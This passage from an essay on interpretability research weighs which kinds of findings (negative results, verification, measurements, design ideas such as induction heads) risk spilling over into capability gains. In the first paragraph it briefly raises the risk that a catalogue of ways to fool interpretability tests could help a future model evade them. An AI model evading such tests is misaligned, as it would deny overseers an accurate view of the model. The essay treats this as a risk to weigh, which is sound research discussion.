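The argument for impractical experiments would still hold if their findings could transfer to frontier models without helping anyone improve them. Negative results come closest to meeting this condition. For example, the finding that several circuits can pass the same test has held up in language models, and it gives engineers no design to copy. The main risk is that a detailed list of ways to fool interpretability tests could help a future model evade them.

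Verification is nearly as good, since it provides assurance without changing the model's capabilities. It could still have commercial effects, because a company that can show its system is reliable may use it in more places. Whether that counts as spillover depends on whether the worry is wider use and more revenue, or more powerful models, which verification doesn't directly help anyone build.

Measurements vary more in whether they contribute to capability research. The score used to judge data attribution helped researchers develop methods that select better training text. A score for how faithfully a circuit describes a network is less likely to contribute, because raising it improves the description without changing the network. But an engineer might still use a faithful description to find where the network wastes computation.

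Design ideas are the riskiest. H3's designers could use the explanation of induction heads because it described what a network must be able to do, and because they could check within minutes, using a two-layer model, whether a new layer did it. Many interpretability researchers hope most of all to find explanations of this kind. Someone choosing between projects could ask whether the result would suggest a change to a network and a quick test of whether the change helps. The XOR circuits suggest neither, but a complete account of why some networks generalise better than others would probably suggest both.
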